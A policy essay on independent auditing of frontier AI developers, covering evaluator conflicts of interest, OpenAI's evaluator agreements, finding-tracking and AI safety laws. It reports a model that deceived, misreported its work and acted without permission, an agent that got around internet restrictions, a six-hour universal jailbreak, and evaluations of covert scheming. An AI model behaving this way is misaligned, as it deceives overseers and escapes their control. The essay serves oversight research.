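Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and sent the results to the regulator. The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants still chose and paid their auditors, and the price of an audit was often less than the measurements cost.

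The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average.
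- Engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per plant and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

At the end of the second year, the researchers also took repeat readings at plants under the old system. The approximate figures below are derived from their estimates.

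| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat readings | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system thus cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulates in the air, while the repeat readings showed that 59 per cent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings, so many auditors were probably making up numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

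Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants under the new one. The new system therefore did not succeed merely by attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator mostly used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few plants under the old system had very high readings. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

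The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but every auditor in the new system started receiving it at the same time. The trial also lasted only two years. In a longer trial, the people repeating the readings might have started to collude with the auditors.

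### Would it work with a handful of AI developers?

The audit firms that worked under both systems show that the same auditor can report differently when its incentives change. Readers therefore need to know who chose an evaluator, who pays it and who checks its work, as well as its reputation.

The market for AI evaluation is much smaller than the audit market in the trial. In the trial's first year, 42 firms audited plants in the sample, and an auditor who upset one plant could look for work at hundreds of others. An evaluator who upsets OpenAI or Anthropic may lose a large part of the available work. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not been enough to keep reporting reliable without a regulator.

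Gujarat's plants also faced closure if they did not submit an audit, yet around 30 per cent submitted none in a given year. AI developers have mostly let evaluators in voluntarily, so a company that dislikes a randomly chosen evaluator could withdraw.

Finally, nobody can measure whether the risk of a catastrophe is "very low" in the way that a second team can remeasure a chimney's emissions. Individual test results are easier to check, because a developer can store the exact model that an evaluator tested, whereas a plant's emissions change from day to day. Paying evaluators for accuracy could work for test scores, but it might encourage them to spend their time on those and neglect the harder judgements.

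### Enron and the Boeing 737 MAX

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions in consulting fees from it. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001, and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions. One case can't show how much the consulting fees mattered, but it shows that a large, well-known firm can fail the people who rely on its audits. Accenture is in a similar position at Anthropic. NPR reports that Accenture evaluates Anthropic's safeguards while working with another part of the company to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and that the press releases about the evaluation did not address the potential conflict. Accenture's findings may still be unbiased, but both companies should explain how they keep the two kinds of work apart.

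With the Boeing 737 MAX, the conflict of interest was inside the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the work of certifying that a design is safe to aircraft makers' employees. Boeing employees did some of this work on MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically and that contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees doing the FAA's work. Those employees had the access and expertise that outside AI evaluators usually lack, but Boeing controlled their careers. Evaluators embedded at an AI developer should therefore not be employed by it, and a government that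 relies on evaluators needs enough experts of its own to question them.

### Who pays the evaluators?

METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. METR has acknowledged that such benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies", as NPR reports.

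METR can increasingly afford to refuse fees. CNBC reports that in August 2026 METR announced commitments of about $71 million, raised over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and donations don't give it access to unreleased models.

Apollo Research takes the opposite view of fees, saying in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks for a fair market rate because evaluators deserve proper pay. It refuses work where the payment depends on the result, and it bars staff from evaluating a company in which they have a financial interest. It also refuses unrelated grants and investments from organisations it evaluates.

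*About Apollo* says that Apollo Research has since become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and offers Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents. If a developer bought Watcher, Apollo would be evaluating its own customer. The published norms do not mention product sales, so Apollo should extend them to cover such sales.

OpenAI compensates some outside assessors with money or subsidised computing, according to a summary of its policy by Stan Ventures, and says the payment never depends on the findings. That rules out paying for favourable findings, but an assessor may still worry that unfavourable ones will keep it from being hired again.

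Investors are also funding evaluators. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, citing the urgency of the work, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

### From the September pledges to the November agreements

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Altman committed to "employee-like access". OpenAI's agreements of 16 November were narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes many of the terms.

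| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | One large training run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, and no public results about internal-only ones |
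| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training to help find and fix bad behaviour | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a broader test of the company's monitoring, but have not settled its scope. Transluce and OpenAI hope to follow the first pilot with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect release decisions.

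Goodfire's role looks more like consultancy than auditing. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might later be sold has a reason to stay on good terms with a potential buyer.

Apollo will have access to relevant code, training data and intermediate versions of models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. Security may justify withholding some files, but selecting the employees lets OpenAI keep Apollo from speaking to those most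 likely to contradict its documents.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, and Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The terms on interviews are stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

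Those terms are better than the ones METR and Redwood Research accepted for their test of OpenAI's monitoring that summer. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redacted material.

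Still, the agreements do not deliver what Altman promised. thezvi points out that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that no assessment covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase. It says assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That seems accurate, but an employee would also hear about problems that nobody had thought to include in the scope of an assessment.

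### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The researchers and the company disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too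 much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company also said that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It declined to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cited sources who said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

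The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI had good reasons that it can't disclose or used a vague rule to remove critics. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, but for a narrower assessment than METR had proposed.

Either way, the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder. Balesni said former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. An engineer who doesn't know what she may say will probably say less, and an evaluator can't tell whether her silence means there is nothing to report. OpenAI could reduce the damage by giving staff written rules on what they may tell each evaluator and promising not to punish anyone for an honest answer within those rules.

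### Remedies and their drawbacks

Publishing the contracts between evaluators and developers would be the easiest remedy. Readers would learn who paid, who chose the interviewees and who could delete a finding, and the next evaluator could ask for terms as good as Apollo's. Some evaluators already make similar disclosures under a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which includes questions about conflicts of interest. But publicity may not change the terms. SecureBio disclosed how short its test of OpenAI's Astra model was, but did not get more time as a result.

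A pooled fund would reduce evaluators' dependence on any one company's money. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, to a fund run by an independent non-profit. The fund would choose the evaluators as well as pay them. But unless the law required contributions, companies could respond to a critical report by threatening to stop them. The fund also would not guarantee access, which is the main thing METR still needs from developers.

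If evaluators were assigned at random, a company could no longer pick a lenient one. But there are few qualified evaluators, and they do different jobs. SecureBio's biologists, for example, could not replace Goodfire's specialists in the inner workings of models. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in fields where this matters. A reasonable compromise would be to have an outside body choose from the teams qualified for a particular task and let the company object to a specific person on security grounds.

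Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest when people change jobs. Internal auditors already have to wait before auditing an area they used to run, and a similar rule could stop former OpenAI staff from evaluating OpenAI for a year. But in an organisation of fewer than 50 people, excluding even three specialists could leave nobody able to do the work. A ban on joining a developer afterwards might also put good researchers off becoming evaluators. It would be more practical to require evaluators to sell their shares in a developer before assessing it, and to disclose any job talks. Koivula and Tlaie would also limit how long an evaluator can work with one company, as the UK does for listed companies' auditors. But Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, so rotation is unlikely to be enough by itself.

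Accreditation would exclude evaluators who lack the necessary skills or security. Fathom, a policy non-profit, wants governments to license organisations that check AI companies against safety criteria. But licensing did not stop many of Gujarat's auditors from reporting false readings. Strict entry requirements could also favour large consulting firms over small research groups that find new kinds of failure.

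After Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. A similar board for AI would be the best protection against careless or compliant evaluators, but it would need legal powers, access to developers' secrets and experts whom the evaluators also want to hire. The American reform still left companies hiring and paying their own auditors, so an AI board should be combined with a pooled fund to pay evaluators.

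An AI overseer could also adopt Gujarat's repeat readings by picking one evaluation in five at random and having a second team rerun some of the tests before seeing the first team's results. The developer would have to keep the tested model and its filters and give the second team access to them, which it has little reason to do unless the law requires it.

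## What makes a company act on an audit finding?

Even an independent auditor can only report a fault, and the company has to fix it. Fixes cost money and delay launches, so auditors track each finding until someone has shown that the fix works.

### From finding to repair

At Larkfield, the invented developer, a monitor raised an alert when an agent reached another company's server, but nobody read the alert for eleven hours. The auditors might record that finding like this.

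| Step | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| Severity | Critical, because an agent can harm outsiders while the alert goes unread |
| Owner | The head of security operations, by name |
| Temporary limit | No unattended agents at night until the repair passes its re-test |
| Deadline | Within 30 days, staff must be reading every critical alert within 30 minutes, day and night |
| Re-test | Auditors trigger five harmless alerts at unannounced times and measure the response |
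| Escalation | If the deadline passes or the re-test fails, the chief audit executive tells the board within two days |

The owner needs the authority to make the repair. A safety researcher who can't hire night staff could not fix this fault. The auditors close the finding after the re-test, because an owner with a deadline has a reason to declare the work finished. If an executive chooses to accept the risk rather than pay for the repair, the record should name the executive and give the reasons, and the board should decide whether it agrees.

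The temporary limit may do more than the deadline to get the problem fixed. The research team can't run agents overnight while the finding is open, so the people who would otherwise ignore the repair have a reason to push for it.

OpenAI set much shorter deadlines for live alerts in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

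On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the August rule covered this alert, staff missed the deadline by a wide margin. Later that month, OpenAI proposed automatically pausing training when nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. This wouldn't help if someone acknowledged the alert promptly but then took two hours to act.

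### Advice, public answers and vetoes

A company can adopt or ignore the recommendations of an advisory audit. METR's review of the gpt-oss experiments was advisory, but METR notes that OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why. That brought the review closer to an audit that the company must answer publicly, where it can still refuse a recommendation but has to give reasons that customers, insurers and journalists can judge. If an auditor has blocking power, the release or training run can't proceed until the auditor is satisfied.

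The argument for giving auditors the power to block a release is that a delay hurts the company, while outsiders would bear much of the harm from a faulty safeguard. A company that only has to reply publicly to a finding can do so with little effort. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that outside testing achieves little if the testers can't verify the result and the company has no obligation to listen.

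Some industry leaders also want outsiders to have this power. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a federal agency like the FAA that could block unsafe models. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States.

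Dean Ball, a former White House staff member, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that American developers in mid-2026 in effect needed the government's permission to release their best models, but that nobody, including the administration, knew what standard they had to meet. He expected officials without a standard to refuse every request.

A veto could also make auditors less candid. If a critical finding would cost the company millions, an auditor who hopes to be invited back will feel pressure to call the fault minor. Internal auditors who approve releases are making management decisions, which compromises their independence. Executives may also feel less responsible for a launch that an auditor has approved.

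Most of these objections apply to a general veto. A narrower arrangement would set the conditions for release in advance, such as a re-test of every critical repair by an outside team. The auditor would certify only whether the company had met them, and the board or a regulator would hear appeals. This would address Ball's complaint and leave management decisions to managers, though the auditor would still be under pressure to certify.

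### GPT-5.5 and the missing re-test

OpenAI reported in GPT-5.5's system card that the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert work, and that the jailbreak also worked when the model was acting as an agent. The safeguards were protecting against a real ability, since the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours.

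OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final set-up worked. OpenAI released the model anyway. Its internal Safety Advisory Group had found that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, and the institute had no power to delay the release.

As other evidence, OpenAI reported that the final set-up blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak (a way of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse) from separate campaigns by outside red teams. This shows that the safeguards stopped attacks OpenAI already knew about, but not that a fresh expert would need much longer than six hours to find a new one. Transformer accepts that the updated safeguards may have been robust, and that monitoring users and banning accounts added protection. Even so, once OpenAI had fixed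 the configuration, another six-hour attempt would have taken no more than a working day.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission and at times used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

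In this case, an internal finding clearly changed what OpenAI did. The company made the decision itself, and none of the public accounts mentions an outside body or law that required it. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it in later GPT-6 models, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

However, paying customers would also dislike a model that misreports its work, so safety and commercial interest favoured the same choice. Sam Altman treated the decision as fairly routine and said the model would not have been good for users. The decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers love but criminals could misuse, which is closer to its position with GPT-5.5.

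In the quoted remarks, Jain also doesn't say what score would have met the standard. Unless OpenAI publishes that score, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the next version met the same standard or an easier one.

### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. An auditor who found the safeguards inadequate could therefore cite a rule requiring a pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge.

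No audit finding prompted the change. Anthropic said that the overall danger depends on every developer, and that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separated what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. Some commitments apply only if Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

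The new policy relies more on public disclosure. Anthropic must publish risk reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it will grade its own progress. It calls these goals "not hard commitments". In April, Anthropic said it had met two of them, launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how data retention could improve its safeguards. Outsiders can follow progress on goals like these, but starting a project or finishing a report does not show that a safeguard works.

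Anthropic could rewrite the policy because it was voluntary. The company has since clarified that it can still pause whenever it considers this appropriate. That may be useful in a crisis, but because pausing is optional, an auditor can't cite the company for not doing it.

Its argument about competitors has some merit, but it supports a common rule for all developers better than no rule. Anthropic seems to agree, since Version 3.0 says the best approach is probably for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate.

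### Safety cases before training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, before anyone considers releasing it.

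On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In them, OpenAI says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, though OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

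The procedure is described in more detail by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article in the Chinese financial press:

1. The documentation covers how the training discourages bad behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors it.
2. Another team member writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
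4. Auditors receive enough access to check the claims.
5. If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, a prepared plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect.

This is a power to block the run, but executives hold it, and a head of research has an interest in the run going ahead. A determined head of safety could stop the run alone, provided the chief executive can't simply replace her. thezvi would extend the veto to the board and to technical staff, so that no single level of management holds it alone.

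According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and that each model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release. It said only that the Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the board "may" examine these decisions.

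OpenAI wrote the guidelines after incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, and it can revise them, just as Anthropic revised its pledge. They would be more convincing if OpenAI disclosed a case in which a reviewer used the veto and the run stopped.

### Time, dissent and publication

Suppose a repair takes five working days and the re-test three. If an evaluator reports a serious fault a week before launch, the company must either postpone the launch or skip the re-test. Executives could avoid this by reserving eight working days between the end of testing and the launch, and by not announcing a launch date until the re-test is over. Some faults will take longer. The 14-business-day limit in the gpt-oss review kept the work moving but excluded any fault that needed a bigger repair.

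Employees may know about a fault long before an auditor does. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026. In an essay quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough, and that the remedy has to go deeper than specific rules or new laws, to the companies' culture. thezvi adds that people determined to game the rules will always be able to. OpenAI's compulsory dissent could help, because its author is assigned to criticize and doesn't have to volunteer. But a dissenter might still write cautiously after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

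Anthropic has a policy against retaliation towards staff who report breaches of its scaling policy. Such a policy is most likely to work if the person who handles a complaint is outside the employee's chain of command and can halt a dismissal while investigating. An auditor could check what happened to the careers of the last few people who complained.

Publishing unresolved findings puts pressure on a company even when nobody can block its decision. METR reported that OpenAI did not fully meet its request for clear danger thresholds, and outsiders know about the unverified GPT-5.5 safeguards partly because OpenAI disclosed them in its system card. But readers learned of both too late to influence the release. The board should receive a list of open critical findings before it or the executives approve a launch. The company could publish a version of this list with the model, then report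 in the next system card which faults it has since repaired. If the details would help attackers, it could publish only the number and severity of the open findings until the repairs are finished.

### How a finding becomes a formality

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". For example, if an audit found that a model answers ten of a thousand requests for help with biological weapons, the company could easily record the finding without acting on it.

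The auditors report the finding two days before launch. Managers point out that six of the model's ten answers contain only textbook material, and the auditors lower the severity from critical to medium. The record names "the safety team" as the owner and sets a deadline at the end of the next quarter. The model goes on sale. Engineers then train it to refuse those ten requests. When the auditors send the same ten again, it refuses them all. An engineer who thinks slightly different requests would still work doesn't mention it, because a colleague who raised a similar doubt was moved to another project.

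The record now has a severity rating, an owner, a deadline and a successful re-test. The board reads that the company closed every finding on time, and nothing about the fault appears in public. A director could still uncover the problem by asking who lowered the severity rating and whether the re-test used any new requests.

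## What do laws and government agreements require?

As of December 2026, no American state law in force requires frontier AI developers to hire an independent auditor. Illinois will be the first state to require one, starting in January 2028. The European Union already expects outside evaluation from developers that have signed its code of practice, with two exceptions. Elsewhere, developers either evaluate themselves or voluntarily let outsiders do it.

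The thresholds in the table count the arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

| Instrument | Who is covered | Who checks | What they examine | Who gets the result | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | The developer, plus outside evaluators in most cases if it signed the code | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards and security | The EU's AI Office | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
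| California SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | The developer | Catastrophic risks | The public and state officials | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, if computing also cost over $100 million | The developer | Catastrophic risks | The public and state officials | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
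| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | The developer, plus an independent auditor every year | Compliance with the law and internal controls | The public and state officials, with redactions | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who want a state designation | A state agency | Expertise and independence | The agency and the legislature | Criteria due by January 2028 | Loss of designation |
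| California AB 1405 | Anyone selling certain AI audits | A state agency | Registration and conduct | The public, through a registry | January 2029 | Removal and referral to the attorney general |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator | Whether controls and monitoring work | A committee of the board | September 2026 | None |
| UK and US testing agreements | Developers that agree | Government testers | Mostly dangerous capabilities and safeguards | The developer and the government | Varies | None |

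### The European Union

The EU AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that put general-purpose models on the European market. A company has extra duties if its model carries "systemic risk", meaning that the model's capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. It must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, but it may do all the testing itself. It must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

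Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Its Safety and Security chapter requires each signatory to make someone, such as a chief audit executive, responsible for assuring the board or a similar independent body that the signatory's risk assessments and safeguards are adequate. That person should have support from an internal audit function or an equivalent, and from outsiders where appropriate.

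Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. The second is for a developer that searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint one. That developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and explain the missing evaluation in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

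The second exception could be used often, because there are few qualified evaluators and most of them are small. The exception is still better than letting an unqualified firm do the work just to meet the requirement.

A developer can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but it has to show in another way that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, fine developers and order a model off the market. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and their access may include source code.

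### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, according to the privacy organisation EPIC. It is a pared-down version of SB 1047, which would have required annual third-party audits but which the governor vetoed in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) follow the same pattern. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the three laws are very similar, except that Illinois also requires an audit. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and send state officials its assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents.

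Illinois law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) reports that California uses the same figures, while New York sets the casualty threshold at 100 people. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident in Illinois and New York, and 15 days in California.

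None of the three laws clearly lets an injured member of the public sue a developer for breaking the law's safety rules. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly rule out such suits, while California has no comparable exclusion but lets only its attorney general seek civil penalties. California lets employees sue over retaliation. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In Illinois, a large developer must give safety staff an anonymous way to report problems, give monthly updates to anyone who reports one, and tell its officers and directors about the reports every quarter.

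### The Illinois audit

From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act. That section covers the safety framework, the reports published with new models, the summaries of risk from internal use, and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report incidents to the state is in Section 15, so the audit doesn't cover it directly. But the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, and an auditor can check whether the company does what it described.

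The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough power. The report must state whether the company "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also list the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, their method, and the kinds of information they reviewed, and a lead auditor must sign it.

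If a developer promises in its framework to add filters once a model can help with a biological weapon, the auditor would check whether the developer kept that promise. The Act does not require the auditor to repeat the developer's test or to judge whether the developer set a sensible threshold for adding filters.

Developers choose and pay their auditors, but they may not make the fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether this rule would disqualify a consulting firm that also sells the developer's products.

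Auditors have a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes under the Act. The company may require them to read these materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. These precautions are reasonable for model weights, but an auditor who can't take notes on a decision record will have trouble documenting a finding about it.

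Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The company may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but as far as possible it must describe what it removed and why. The two offices can also request access to the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. Yet the Act also exempts any unredacted copies they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some.

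Only the attorney general can sue for the larger penalties. A developer can be fined for skipping the audit, failing to report a critical incident, making a false statement about its safety measures or breaking its own framework. The fine depends on severity and can't exceed $1 million for a first violation or $3 million for a later one. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is trivial. The published audit may therefore put more pressure on them than the fine does.

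The first audit reports could take some time to appear because the Act sets a date for developers to start hiring auditors but no deadline for finishing the first audit. From January 2027, large developers must have a current disclosure statement with details of their ownership and contacts, or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. Levi and colleagues suggest that large developers consider a trial audit before the audit requirement begins.

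### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 tells the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise and are free from control by the companies they assess. Auditors may charge market rates, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending an auditor for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity.

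*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for third-party assessments. The law states that developers do not have to hire a third-party assessor or undergo an audit to operate in California.

If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its AI, the court can still consider an audit done to one of the identified standards, but the audit doesn't settle the case. Under an early draft, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts in some lawsuits would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The final version is safer for the public because a certificate from a lenient auditor gives the developer less protection, but developers also have less reason to pay for an audit.

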